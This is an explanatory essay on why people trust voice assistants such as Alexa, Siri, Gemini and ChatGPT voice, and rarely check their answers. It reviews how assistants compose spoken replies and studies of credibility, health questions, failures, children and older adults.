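# Why people trust what voice assistants tell them and rarely check it

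## How a voice assistant arrives at one spoken answer

A voice assistant is software that takes a spoken request and replies in speech. Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant made such software familiar during the 2010s, and chatbots such as ChatGPT now have similar voice modes. People talk to assistants on phones, on watches, in cars and through smart speakers, which are household loudspeakers with an assistant built in and often no screen. Many requests are commands to play a song or set a timer. When people ask for facts, they usually hear one reply, with no list of alternatives. The way assistants produce that reply has changed a great deal since 2025, but most research on whether people believe it is older than that.

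### From the question to the reply

Suppose someone standing at an open fridge asks a smart speaker how long cooked rice keeps.

The speaker's microphones are already on, and a small program on the device compares the incoming sound with a short wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google". When it finds a match, the device starts sending the sound for processing, usually to the company's servers. Newer assistants don't always need the wake word. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, a household can turn on a setting that keeps the microphone open for a few seconds after each answer, so that people can ask a follow-up without repeating the wake word. The software then has to distinguish follow-ups from other conversation in the room.

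Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text. Part of the difficulty is knowing when the speaker has finished. Google (2026) said in its April 2026 release notes that its new home assistant now accounts for how fast a person talks, so that it cuts fewer people off mid-sentence. Mistakes at this stage change the question the assistant answers. One student surveyed in *Users’ perceptions of voice assistants (VAs)* (Bilal and Huang, 2025) wanted to call a brother named Josh, and the assistant rang a friend named John. That mistake is obvious, but one in a factual question can be much harder to notice. If the software mistakes "rice" for "ribs" and the assistant replies only "three to four days", the user can't tell from the reply that it misheard.

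The software then interprets the text by deciding what sort of request it is and filling in whatever the person left out. The rice question is a request for information, not a command, and it is about cooked rice, presumably kept in the fridge rather than in the freezer or on the worktop, though the person never said so. Assistants make such guesses all the time. Since March 2026, for instance, Google's home assistant has used the address stored in the household's app when somebody asks about the weather without naming a place.

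Once the assistant has settled on an answer, a speech synthesiser reads it out. The user can choose the voice, and the companies describe the choices by temperament. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lists one voice as "Confident and optimistic" and another as "Composed and direct". Amazon (2025) offers four personality styles for the new Alexa, among them Brief and Sassy, which change its tone but not its capabilities. Listeners normally read something into how sure a person sounds, but an assistant's confident tone may come from a settings menu, so it is poor evidence that the answer is well founded.

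### Fetched answers and composed answers

Until recently, assistants mostly fetched answers that somebody had already written or entered as facts. Bilal and Huang list their usual sources as web search engines, encyclopaedias such as Wikipedia, question-and-answer sites such as Quora, and the companies' own stores of facts. A store of facts suited questions with short, fixed answers, such as the height of a mountain, because the software could look up the number and put it into a ready-made sentence. The rice question would more likely have gone to a web search, from which the assistant picked a passage on one page and read it aloud, sometimes naming the website first. Outside companies could also supply answers through their own apps, which Amazon calls skills. If the software found no match, it generally told the user that it could not help.

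Assistants built on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, compose an answer word by word instead of reading out a stored passage. They may search the web first and base the answer on the results, or rely on the model's training alone. Either way, the sentence the listener hears may not appear on any web page.

*Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini* (Chen and Alexander, 2026) gives Google's example of a person asking what the weather will be like for a team's next baseball game. The assistant has to find out when the game is, then where it is, then the forecast for that place and time, and combine these into one reply. An older assistant could have given such an answer only if somebody had already written it. The newer method is clearly more convenient, but the listener hears only the final reply. If the assistant has the wrong date for the game, it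 can give an accurate forecast for the wrong day.

The two generations overlap. Amazon says the new Alexa combines language models with Alexa's existing knowledge base and uses groups of systems, which it calls "experts", for particular kinds of task. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, reported that a routing system picks a model for each request and that Amazon has agreements with large news organisations to ground the answers. The same voice may therefore deliver answers produced in quite different ways, even to questions asked a minute apart.

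### The assistants in use in late 2026

Alexa+, the new version of Amazon's assistant, runs on models from Amazon and the AI company Anthropic, according to Amazon (2026). It is open to every customer in the United States, at no extra cost with a Prime subscription or for $19.99 a month without one. It is also available in Canada. As of July 2026, customers in Brazil, Mexico and six European countries, including the UK and Germany, had early access.

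Google is replacing Google Assistant on speakers and displays with Gemini for Home, named after its family of language models. Google's announcement, *Gemini for Home*, described the old assistant as "a transactional tool, not a collaborative partner". Google suggests asking the new one why a dishwasher will not drain, or how to explain to a five-year-old why the sky is blue. These questions call for a diagnosis or an explanation, whereas people used to typically ask for a timer or a weather report. Early access covers 20 countries, and a household that switches cannot switch back. Other homes still use Google Assistant, which Google will retire on home devices on 2 August 2027, according to Schenck (2026) in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*.

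Apple released Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, on 14 September 2026, according to the company's dated list of announcements. Introducing the product in June, Apple (2026) said that it can fetch current information from the web on almost any topic and generate an answer from it, though only on fairly recent devices (for phones, an iPhone 15 Pro or later). Apple also said that Siri AI would not be available in China for the time being, nor at first on iPhones in the European Union. Apple's newest smart speaker was due on 30 October without Siri AI, which a later software update will add, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says HomePod Mini 2 Won't Support Siri AI Right Away* (2026).

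ChatGPT's voice mode began in a chatbot rather than a smart speaker. OpenAI's *Using voice* (2025) describes it as a two-way conversation in real time, unlike dictation, which only turns the user's speech into text. Engadget's *Now you can use ChatGPT Voice without leaving your chat* reports that a live transcript appears on the screen as the user talks, along with maps and photographs. Since September 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), voice mode has been able to use the company's stronger text models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, when a question needs a search or harder reasoning.

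With the new generation of voice assistants, the company whose name people know may not have made the model that composes the answer. Amazon's Alexa+ relies partly on Anthropic. Hall (2026) reported in *Apple unveils new Siri AI, dedicated app, and enhanced Apple Intelligence features* that a collaboration with Google's Gemini is behind Apple's AI features. People who say they trust Apple or distrust Amazon may be judging a company that did only part of the work.

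It is hard to say how many people use these assistants. Amazon puts the number of Alexa devices at over 600 million, but that figure counts a household with three speakers three times and presumably includes speakers no one uses. Tens of millions of customers joined the early-access programme for Alexa+, and Amazon reports that people interact with it more than twice as much as before. Music, video and control of the home are the established uses. The company also mentions longer conversations about the news, and customers who ask Alexa to settle arguments at the dinner table, a clear case of one answer deciding a question. However, these are Amazon's own figures, and they do not show how many people use Alexa to look up facts rather than for tasks such as turning off the lights.

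Bilal and Huang surveyed undergraduates at an American university between November 2021 and April 2022, when the assistants were still of the older kind. The 150 students whose responses were usable spoke to an assistant nearly 15 times a week on average. Asked about their most satisfying experience, nearly half described a request that the assistant had carried out correctly, such as setting a reminder for the right day. About a third described accurate and relevant information, and Bilal and Huang quote one student who asks about sports, and about actors while watching television. The group was small and nearly all of them owned iPhones, so the findings may not apply well to older people or to the new assistants. Still, a wrong answer to many of the factual questions people ask aloud, like those about sports or actors, would do almost no harm.

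### What a page of results would have shown

The speaker gives the person at the fridge one number. A search engine would have returned a list of titles, each with the name of a website, a line or two of text and sometimes a date. The rice might keep for one day according to one site and four according to another. The person would have learned, without trying to, that the advice varies, and could have preferred a food-safety agency to a recipe blog.

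Researchers at the IWM, an institute in Tübingen that studies how people learn with media, built the project *digilog@bw* (2019 to 2022) around the contrast between text search and voice assistants. According to the project's description, a text search produces several results that users can compare and evaluate, while a speaker without a screen usually gives a single spoken answer that the device has selected. Users therefore lose most of the cues they would use to choose a result themselves (the look of a site, its name, its place among the others).

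The contrast is less sharp than it was in 2019. Search engines now often put a written AI summary above the list of links, so many people who type a question also read one composed answer. Many voice assistants also have a screen. In November 2026, Google began adding a "Sources" option to some of its smart displays, which users can tap to see which websites the assistant used, according to *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026). Speakers without a screen can't offer this option. ChatGPT's written answers link to sources, but when OpenAI launched a new voice system, it did not explain how spoken answers would handle those links, as Search Engine Journal pointed out.

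Speech also goes by at its own pace. A reader can skim, reread a sentence or keep one page open while looking at another, whereas a listener has to remember the answer or ask again. A transcript or saved conversation avoids this problem if the person later looks at it on a phone.

### Trust, belief and action

Whether people trust these answers too much depends on what "trust" means, since the everyday word covers several different things. Suppose a woman suspects that Amazon records more of what happens in her kitchen than it admits. She still asks Alexa how long rice keeps, and the answer is four days. She believes it because it sounds about right. But she throws away her three-day-old rice because she is cooking for a toddler and would rather not risk it.

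*Trust* here means general confidence in the device or the company behind it, and hers is low, at least where Amazon is concerned. *Message credibility* is how true a person judges a particular statement to be, and she finds the statement about rice highly credible. *Reliance* means acting on an answer, whatever a person says about trusting it, and she did not rely on this one. A hungrier neighbour might doubt the answer and still eat the rice.

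She also did no *checking*, which means taking any step to test an answer, such as asking Alexa for its source or looking the matter up elsewhere. She threw the rice away as a precaution, without finding out whether four days was correct.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that rises and falls with the source's reliability. It can be judged only over many answers. Suppose an assistant is right about cooking 95 times in 100 and about medicines 70 times in 100. A person with calibrated trust would believe its answers about cooking more readily than its answers about medicines. Someone who believed both equally would be over-trusting it on medicines, even when a particular answer was right. High trust alone therefore does not show over-trust, because one also needs to know how often the assistant is wrong. Rare checking does not show it either, since hardly anyone would bother to verify an actor's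 name.

Surveys often blur these distinctions. Bilal and Huang asked their students to rate, on a single five-point scale, how far they trusted the accuracy of the information their assistants gave them, and more than two-thirds expressed high trust. These ratings cover an assistant's answers in general and don't show whether a student would have believed or acted on any particular one.

There are three main views of how people treat a voice assistant's answers. The first is that people are too trusting and accept a fluent spoken answer more readily than the assistant's record justifies. The second is that people are selective, accepting an answer about the weather or a football score but looking elsewhere when more depends on it. The third is that the format matters more than people's attitudes, because a single spoken answer gives even a doubtful listener little to check.

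## The view that people trust spoken answers too readily

Sonja Utz, a communication professor in Tübingen, and Franziska Gaiser, who wrote a doctoral thesis on smart speakers at the IWM there, make the fullest case that people are too trusting of spoken answers. In *Before buying a voice assistant for Christmas, you should worry about misinformation*, Utz (2024) notes that people who use the web have mostly learned to ask who runs a site and whether it is trying to sell them something. Utz argues that they don't do this with a voice assistant, and that they don't realise how much the conversational form adds to an answer's credibility. Utz advises anyone giving a speaker as a present to consider how it will be used, and to tell the recipient to stay sceptical if they will look things up with it and not just play music and control lights.

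Gaiser and Utz, in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, found that people rated the same text as slightly more credible when a smart speaker read it out than when it looked like a search result. They did not establish why, and called for research into the processes responsible. Several possible explanations lead to different predictions, so it matters which is right, particularly now that assistants hold longer conversations and often show a transcript.

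### Treating the assistant as a person

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people apply the social rules they use with each other to computers and other media, even though they know a computer is not a person. On this account, a few social cues, such as a voice or turn-taking, are enough to trigger habits learned with other people. For example, Pradhan, Lazar and Findlater (2019), in *Use of Intelligent Voice Assistants by Older Adults with Low Technology Use*, gave Alexa speakers to seven people and found that about one command in seven was small talk, such as "thank you" or "good morning". One woman kept calling the device "Alexis" and explained that she might get a person's name wrong in the same way.

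Utz extends this from manners to belief. When a friend says that the chemist closes at six, hardly anyone asks for a source, and asking would be a little rude. People generally presume that whoever is talking to them is telling the truth. This works well enough with friends, who usually know when the chemist closes and can expect a complaint if they are wrong. An assistant has no such stake in being right, but if it sounds like a person, listeners may extend the same presumption to it. That would explain why listeners in Gaiser and Utz's experiments believed answers with no source as much as answers credited to a reputable one.

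If this explanation is right, a typed chatbot that takes turns should gain some of the same credibility without sound, and there is evidence that it does. According to IWM's *Interaction and Intelligence* (2024), Utz's group found that people judge information more credible when it comes as a dialogue, because a dialogue creates "social presence", the feeling of being with somebody. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* reports experiments in which social presence mediated the effect, meaning that it statistically accounted for at least part of the link between the conversational format and higher credibility. However, the participants only watched or listened to what looked like somebody else's exchange with the software. The researchers expected a stronger effect in a real conversation, which is plausible, but they did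 not test it.

Newer work on chatbots built on large language models also fits this view, though it concerns conversational search rather than smart speakers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that people relied on chatbots too much even when they had access to fact-checking, and that a warm conversational manner contributed indirectly to this overreliance.

The presumption of truth would also help explain why people rarely check. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, an experiment on search engines that compose their answers, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) found that people were more likely to verify information they already doubted. A listener who presumes that an answer is true has no such doubt and so would be less likely to check it.

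Still, the rules of conversation don't always favour belief. If a friend recommends a restaurant and goes quiet when asked about the food, most people draw a conclusion from the silence. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* reports that when people chose a restaurant with some of the information missing, a conversational format could change their choice. Treating a machine as a person might therefore make users warier of an evasive answer as well as more accepting of a confident one, though Utz's account deals only with acceptance.

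### The shortcuts a voice may trigger

Gaiser and Utz took their main theory, the MAIN model, from the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar, who proposed it in 2008. According to the model, features of a technology set off mental shortcuts that people use to judge credibility, often without examining the content. The name stands for four groups of features. *Modality* is the form in which the information arrives, such as text or speech. *Agency* is who or what appears to be its source. *Interactivity* is how far the user can act on the system and get a response, and *navigability* is how easily the user can move around in the information, for example by following links. A smart speaker without a screen delivers information as speech, seems to be the source of that information, and allows some back-and-forth, but it gives the user almost nothing to navigate.

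One of the shortcuts is the realism heuristic, which leads people to trust content more when it resembles the real world. A spoken reply is closer to ordinary life than a snippet of text on a results page, so it should seem more credible. But Sundar also describes a machine heuristic, which leads people to see machines as more objective than humans and free of their biases. An assistant might therefore gain credibility by seeming either human or mechanical, which makes the model hard to refute once the results are known. To test it properly, researchers need to predict in advance which shortcut people will use and what effect it will have.

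Some findings suggest that people respond to surface cues. *Speed Dating with Voice User Interfaces* reports three studies with families, in which participants saw devices with a stronger social embodiment as more trustworthy and more competent. *Effects of communication style, anthropomorphic setting and individual differences on older adults* reports a more troubling result. Researchers gave a health assistant either an ordinary profession or a medical background, and older adults preferred the one with the medical background. The researchers recommended such a character as an effective way to improve trust, even though an invented career is no evidence that the medical advice is sound.

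An assistant's resemblance to its user may be another such cue. *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests*, a news item from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, describes a study in which 401 people completed a personality survey and disclosed whether they were vaccinated against Covid-19. Snyder, one of the researchers, said the team was surprised that similarity could persuade unvaccinated people to consider vaccination, and warned that the effect could also be misused.

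Gaiser and Utz themselves describe the earlier research comparing speech with text as inconclusive. A 2021 study of messaging apps by Sundar and colleagues, for example, found that people believed video more than text or audio, but did not believe audio more than text. Some older studies of online news even found text more believable. Sound alone therefore seems unlikely to make information more believable in every setting. Any advantage probably depends on the voice belonging to something that appears to answer.

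### Speech that cannot be reread

The last explanation concerns the difference between hearing and reading, not whether people treat machines as people. In *Hearing or Reading*, Utz gives the example of a text about appendicitis that the Tübingen researchers used in an experiment. It listed the most common symptoms, then stated in the next sentence that about 80 percent of patients do not have the typical symptoms. A person can see that these statements contradict each other without any medical knowledge. But a listener can't look back, and so has to remember the first statement while taking in the second. According to Utz, people recognised such contradictions less often when they heard them than when they read them.

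The difficulty of listening would make errors harder to catch, but it gives no reason for people to find a correct answer more credible when they hear it. Social explanations, such as the appeal of a human-like speaker, predict that voice makes both correct and incorrect answers more credible. In Gaiser and Utz's experiments, most of the voice's advantage was on inaccurate answers, which fits the difficulty of listening better than the social explanations.

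The length of the answer also matters. "Three to four days" is easy to remember, and if that is the wrong figure for cooked rice, rereading it would not help. The problem should be worse with explanations of several sentences, which assistants built on large language models give far more readily than older ones did, and milder when the user can see a transcript.

Research on mental effort is inconclusive. Gaiser and Utz suggest that listening may take more effort than reading and leave less capacity for criticism. But they also cite work on teaching materials in which spoken presentation reduced effort, and a 2021 study in which people processed information from a text-based assistant less than information from a voice-based one. In Sundar's model, the novelty of talking to a machine may also distract people from what it says. If so, the effect should fade as people get used to their speakers.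 An experiment in which people hear six answers from an unfamiliar device can't test this.

### What users do at home

Gaiser defended the thesis in March 2026. IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) reports her finding that users appreciate the convenience of smart speakers and rarely question the answers. That finding is nearly the whole of this first view, but IWM's report gives no figure for "rarely" and does not describe how she measured it. In their two experiments, Gaiser and Utz asked people how credible an answer was but did not measure whether anyone tried to check it, so the experiments can't supply the figure. Gaiser sees some promise in interactive functions for verifying an answer, provided that users engage with them "instead of simply accepting the initial spoken answer".

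For evidence of how people use a speaker at home, we have to go back to a 2019 study by Pradhan and colleagues, which used the older Alexa. They put an Echo Dot, a small Amazon speaker, in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83 and followed their use for three weeks. None had used a voice assistant before, and all used a computer, smartphone or tablet less than once a day, if at all. The researchers interviewed them every week, had an automated system call them most evenings to ask about their day with the device, and collected the log of their commands.

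After the researchers removed unusable commands, such as unintelligible ones and bare wake words, 1,049 remained, of which 366 were requests for information. The novelty of some other uses wore off quickly. Music fell from 24% of commands in the first week to 3% in the third, while information stayed at about 35% throughout. Health was the largest single topic, with 16% of the requests for information, or roughly 59 questions (miscellaneous questions made up 18%). Six of the seven people asked about health, including Parkinson's disease, diabetes, Prozac and the right range for blood pressure.

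An 83-year-old woman was arguing with a friend about a fact concerning a celebrity. She asked Alexa and told the friend where the answer came from, and the friend said "Oh, okay". She explained that without the device she would still have believed she was right but could not have proved it, and she was pleased to have "a source that I could quote". Both women apparently accepted Alexa itself as the source and left the matter there.

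A 71-year-old participant meant to be more careful. She wanted to check Alexa's information on her computer, but the computer was slow and needed repair, and she never did. She also used Alexa to check what her doctor said. She asked how to control diabetes besides taking medicine, and Alexa mentioned exercise and diet. If somebody else tells you the same thing as your doctor, she reasoned, "it must be true". She was treating Alexa as an independent second opinion without knowing where its answer came from, although comparing two sources is sensible and the advice here was ordinary.

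A study of seven people can show that such things happen, and sometimes why. The woman with the broken computer did not check, but she was not simply credulous either, and a survey that recorded only whether she had checked would have missed the difference. But so small a study cannot show how common any of this is, and Pradhan and colleagues chose participants who seldom used computers, so checking was unusually hard for them compared with, say, a student who has a phone in hand.

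The study also does not show that people trusted Alexa too much. The logs contain what people said to Alexa but not its replies, so nearly all of its answers may have been right. Even in this small group, trust had limits. The only man used Alexa's reminders alongside other methods, never alone, and did not want to put his "life in the hands of a machine" for important medicines.

### The voice, the company and the source

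If people believe a voice assistant because it seems like a person, those who see it as more human-like should trust it more. Seymour and Van Kleek (2021) surveyed 500 users for *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants* and found that those who saw their assistant as more human-like also tended to trust it more. But people might also be trusting the company behind the assistant, such as Amazon or Google, or judging the answer they have just heard.

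In two surveys at a large German university in late 2018, 1,288 students and employees clicked on questions to either Alexa or Google Assistant and watched recorded replies. The exchange began with small talk such as "How are you?", and then the assistant read three news items about Europe's new data protection law without naming a source. Participants rated the credibility of the news, their opinion of the company behind the assistant, and how competent, honest and well-meaning the assistant seemed. They also placed the assistant on a scale from 1 (a thing) to 101 (a person).

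People who classified the assistant as closer to a person trusted it more, but the effect was small. How people classified the assistant and whether they saw it as the source of the news together explained about 6% of the variation in how competent they found it. The company's reputation and the credibility of the news explained a further 32%. The figures for honesty were similar. The two sets of factors explained comparable shares only for good intentions, at 9% and 11%.

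One weakness is that people gave all these ratings in one sitting, and someone who has just found the news convincing will naturally call the newsreader competent. Even so, the calculation attributed any variation that the two sets of factors shared to the personal factors, and they still explained little. At least when an assistant reads the news, the company and the content seem to matter more than the persona.

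The participants were not especially trusting either. On a scale of 1 to 7, they gave the assistants about 4.6 for competence, 3.9 for honesty and 3.4 for good intentions. They considered Amazon and Google highly competent but did not like them much. Users can apparently make these judgements separately. *She’s not listening they are* (Hertog and Fetterolf, 2023) describes Alexa users who distrusted Amazon but still found ways to trust the device in their homes. Those users worried about what Amazon did with their data, not about whether Alexa got its facts right.

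On the scale from thing to person, participants placed the assistant at 17 on average. Nearly a third called it a thing and almost nobody called it a person, but most put it somewhere in between. *Human, Hybrid, or Machine?* therefore treats assistants as hybrids, to which neither the usual standards for trusting people nor those for trusting machines quite apply. This complicates the argument from conversation. Someone can thank Alexa out of habit without believing it as they would a friend, and if users see neither a friend nor a neutral device, it is hard to predict which rules they will follow. The assistant's role may also vary with the product and the user. Sarigul, Schneider and Utz (2025), in *Believe It or Not?*, extend the question of credibility to the assistant's social role and its relationship with the user.

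Regular users may see the assistant as more like a person than those German students and staff did, few of whom owned one. *Voice-Based Assistants as Intermediaries for Sociopolitical Issues* (Greussing, Jonas and Taddicken, 2025) surveyed 803 regular users in Germany in 2022, before assistants built on large language models reached the home. Asked to imagine an assistant answering a question about climate change, Covid-19 or politics, they rated it 4.2 on average on a scale from 0 (a thing) to 10 (a person). One group, about a third of the users, gave an average rating of 5.9 and also turned to the assistant unusually often for help with decisions, such as weighing up an electric car.

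Utz's concern should apply most to people who think of Alexa as partly a person, and Greussing and colleagues suggest that seeing the assistant as human-like might make people less critical. Yet this group attached more importance than any other to hearing where the information came from. Regular users as a whole rated the naming of sources at 5.3 out of 7 and conversation with the assistant at only 4.4. The survey asked what people wanted from an assistant, and people who want a source may not ask for one. But the results suggest that people who see Alexa as partly a person still think sources matter.

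The survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that people generally trusted information from language models less than information from experts, online search, or friends and family. If a conversational manner were enough to make people trust a machine as much as a friend, one would expect language models to rank about level with friends and family. However, the survey asked about language models in general, not spoken answers. Regular users trusted the models more than other people did. They may have grown too comfortable with them, or they may have kept using them because the answers were usually good.

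## The view that people choose carefully when to trust an assistant

On this second view, people learn from experience what an assistant handles well, and they take risky questions, such as those about a lump or a new medicine, to someone else. If regular users trust an assistant because its answers have usually been good, their trust is reasonable. People who choose their questions this way have little need to check the answers.

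Some of the students Bilal and Huang surveyed praised their assistants on weather and traffic but said they went to other sources, such as Wikipedia, for anything complex. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has likewise found that users keep to questions about inconsequential facts. However, these are people's own accounts, and it is easier to say that one would check a serious answer than to do it.

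### Asking Alexa about health

For *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025) sat with 27 people on the American east coast, aged 19 to 80, in the summer and autumn of 2024. The participants described what they were seeing and thinking as they looked for health information. Everyone researched whether St John's wort, a herbal remedy, is effective against depression, which the researchers chose because the science is unsettled. Each person also brought a question of their own, such as whether to take statins or whether to go to hospital for a jellyfish sting. They put both questions to Google, then ChatGPT, then the older kind of Alexa. They spoke their questions only to Alexa, often through its phone app rather than a speaker.

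Seventeen of the 27 said they would not normally ask Alexa such things. Eight said short spoken replies were convenient for low-stakes questions or simple tasks. Alexa usually named a source, unlike ChatGPT at the time, but 11 people found Alexa's sources poor. Eleven also complained that Alexa's answers, or the AI summaries at the top of Google's results, were too brief or too confident to be useful. Four suspected Amazon of steering them towards its own products or content. Most of the native English speakers ignored the voice and read the answer on the screen.

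The participants mostly had good reasons. The more serious the health problem, the more likely they were to say they would compare several sources. They also distinguished usefulness from trust, as 15 of them would use an AI tool's answer to guide further searching even though many doubted it. A person who asks an assistant first and then a pharmacist is using the assistant without relying on it.

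Still, the study was likely to find sceptics. The researchers recruited through acquaintances and deliberately favoured people who would know the technology, so twenty participants had at least an undergraduate degree. At each search, they asked whether the participant trusted the information and why. People aren't normally asked this at home, and the question itself invites them to look for a reason to doubt. Participants also used Alexa last, after they had seen two other answers to the same question. About half said that they trusted an answer more when it matched something they had seen or heard before, but at home the speaker's answer may be the only one they get.

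Since the researchers told everyone to use three platforms, the study can't show who would have looked for a second answer unprompted. Several people did check Alexa's answers by following its "learn more" links, though, and five were frustrated when the links were broken or misleading. One of them had found the answer compelling and asked for more information, but landed on a general Amazon page about asking Alexa medical questions and didn't know how to get back.

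Older people seem to use voice assistants cautiously. In *An Empirical Study of Older Adult’s Voice Assistant Use for Health Information*, Brewer, Pierce and colleagues (2022) surveyed 201 people aged 65 and over, who would have known only the older assistants. The participants asked them health questions to confirm things they already believed, and showed signs of distrusting the replies. According to Wardle and colleagues, they preferred traditional sources, such as talking to a medical professional.

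People who ask an assistant only to confirm what they already believe are less likely to pick up a new mistake, but the answer can strengthen an old one. Someone who wrongly thinks that two painkillers are safe together, and hears Alexa agree, has another reason to believe it. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a statement they have heard before, even a false one, which they call the illusory truth effect. People are also least likely to check another source when the answer agrees with what they already think.

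### What a failure costs

If people learn from experience, failures should lower their trust, and false information should be among the most damaging failures. Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) examined this in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, which studied users of Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant before these were rebuilt on large language models. They collected 199 failures from 107 users and sorted them into 12 kinds. Another 268 users then read one example of each kind, imagined that an assistant they had used had made that mistake, and rated their confidence in the assistant from 0 to 100.

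| Kind of failure | An example from the collection | Confidence that it is capable | Confidence that it is well-meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the wrong meaning of an ambiguous request | Asked the age of the fighter Johnny Walker, it dates the whisky company | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| Wakes up when nobody called it | It interrupts a conference call | 57.9 | 64.2 |
| Gives incorrect information | It gives the wrong closing time for a restaurant | 44.0 | 54.3 |
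| Does not respond to its wake word | It ignores a request for a timer | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Keeps listening after the request has ended | The user gives up and turns off the lights by hand | 38.5 | 47.0 |

Users forgave the confusion over Johnny Walker, apparently because they blamed their own wording. Incorrect information hurt their view of an assistant's competence no more than being ignored did, and less than the assistant listening for too long. Baughan and colleagues suggest that people resent failures that waste their time. On a third measure, confidence that the assistant would not cause harm, incorrect information scored 53.6, the lowest of all 12 kinds of failure. So people do object to false answers, but their sense of how capable an assistant is seems to depend at least as much on whether it is annoying as on whether it is right.

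The same survey offers some support for the idea that people consider the stakes. After reading about a failure, participants rated their trust in the assistant for three tasks on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave it 3.3 for playing a song, 2.3 for texting a colleague and 1.6 for transferring money. However, none of these tasks involved believing a fact, and the mistakes were imagined. The survey also didn't measure trust without a failure, so we can rank the failures but can't tell how much any of them reduced trust.

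Baughan and colleagues also interviewed 12 users about how trust returns. Users typically stopped using the assistant for the task that had gone wrong, kept using it for easier ones, and later tried the failed task again. One person, whose assistant had come up with the wrong name, tapped the contact by hand the next few times, then went back to voice while walking to the car with keys in one hand. Another gave up asking for a particular sweater but kept shopping by voice for groceries. These people were selective about tasks, as the second view predicts. But the first person went back to voice because it was convenient, and there was no sign that the assistant had got better at names.

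The easier tasks that people fell back on included playing music and looking up information. People notice within seconds if the assistant plays the wrong song, but they may not notice a wrong fact, so a series of answers that merely sound right can restore their trust even if they haven't checked any of them.

### Children who test the machine

Some young children do test voice assistants. MIT Technology Review describes how Judith Danovitch, a researcher at the University of Louisville, overheard her four-year-old son asking Siri what colour shirt he was wearing. Asking a question you can already answer is a sensible way to find out what a source knows, and it goes further than saying you have doubts. Silvia Lovato of Northwestern University found that American children did much the same, often with questions about fantasy creatures such as unicorns. Assistants' makers often programmed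 them to answer "I don't know", which made them seem less trustworthy to the children. That judgement was a little harsh, since a reliable source should sometimes admit ignorance.

Danovitch and two colleagues also gave Chinese children aged five to eight conflicting answers to factual questions. For example, the internet's answer was that Mars takes 600 days to go round the sun, while a teacher's was 700 (the true figure is 687). According to MIT Technology Review, the children overwhelmingly believed the teacher, and they even trusted other children over the internet. Danovitch suggests that the internet is hard for a child to picture, whereas trusting a person comes naturally. If so, the children were wary of the internet because it was strange to them, not because they had judged how often it is right.

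Newer research with American children suggests the opposite. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, tested 310 children aged four to six over video calls. A researcher asked the children whether they would put science questions to a voice assistant or to a person. The person was another child in the first experiment and a teacher in the second. The researcher then read out an explanation from each, one informative and the other circular, such as "It rains because water falls from the sky and gets us wet."

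The children preferred the assistant to both the other child and the teacher. They mostly rated its explanations as good even when these were circular, but were evenly divided over a teacher's circular explanations. The comparison favoured the assistant, though, because each child chose the device they knew most about, while the teacher was a stranger in a picture. No assistant spoke, so the results reflect what the children thought of Alexa or Siri, not the effect of its voice.

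It is hard to say how this changes with age. In the comparison with a teacher, six-year-olds favoured the teacher more than four-year-olds did. But Haber and colleagues also cite a study in which seven- and eight-year-olds were more likely than four- and five-year-olds to take factual questions to an assistant rather than a person. *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?* (Guerrero, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues, 2020) describes research that also used a question about the orbit of Mars, with more mixed results than those in the magazine's account of Danovitch's work. On science and history, children aged five to eight had no preference between a teacher and the internet, while adults chose the internet. MIT Technology Review suggests that scepticism gets fuzzier as people grow up. Adults may just as well have learned, correctly, that a website is more reliable than a teacher's memory for the length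 of a year on Mars.

Guerrero and colleagues' own experiment is harder to reconcile with the view that people learn from a source's mistakes. They gave printed questions to 114 Spanish schoolchildren, aged about 7 and 10, and to 57 undergraduates. Each question came with one answer from the participants' own science teacher and another from a website. Partway through, one of the two claimed that the sound a dog makes is called "cratting". Nearly everyone chose the correct word, so they had evidently noticed the mistake, but most did not turn against the source that had made it. Among the 10-year-olds who had favoured one source from the start, 10 of 11 stayed with it after it was wrong, compared with 4 of 11 after it was right.

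Those last groups are very small, and the participants may have taken "cratting" for a joke or judged each answer on its content. One silly mistake is also a weak reason to abandon a teacher. Still, it seems people can notice an error without trusting the source any less.

### Errors that nobody notices

The main weakness of the second view is that experience can teach people only about the errors they notice. Baughan and colleagues could collect only failures that users had noticed and remembered. In one case, a user asked when a Taco Bell closed and the assistant said 1 a.m. The user drove there and found that it had closed at 11.30 p.m. If the user had stayed at home, they would have counted the answer as another success.

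Users can usually catch a mishearing more easily than a false fact, because they know what they asked and can compare the reply with it. In another of these failures, somebody asked for the temperature in Murrieta, California, and got the one for Marietta, Georgia. The reply named the wrong place, so the user could see the mistake without knowing anything about the weather. People generally have to know the true fact to catch a false one, and if they knew it, they would have had little reason to ask.

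*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (Mahmood, Wang and Huang, 2024) gives the best measure of how often people catch obvious errors. The researchers put Echo Dots with the older Alexa in 15 homes for four weeks, with residents aged 66 to 94. A recorder beside each speaker switched on with Alexa's light and ran for ten seconds after it went out, so it captured sighs, corrections and second attempts that the usual logs leave out. The study therefore shows what people did, not just what they remembered or said they would do.

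About a quarter of the 2,552 exchanges went wrong, including 43% of factual questions and more than half of health questions. People visibly noticed about 80% of these breakdowns, and mostly responded by trying again rather than complaining. When one man asked about Joe Biden's family, Alexa misheard it as "virus family" and began reading about a tropical virus, and he congratulated it on answering a question he had not asked.

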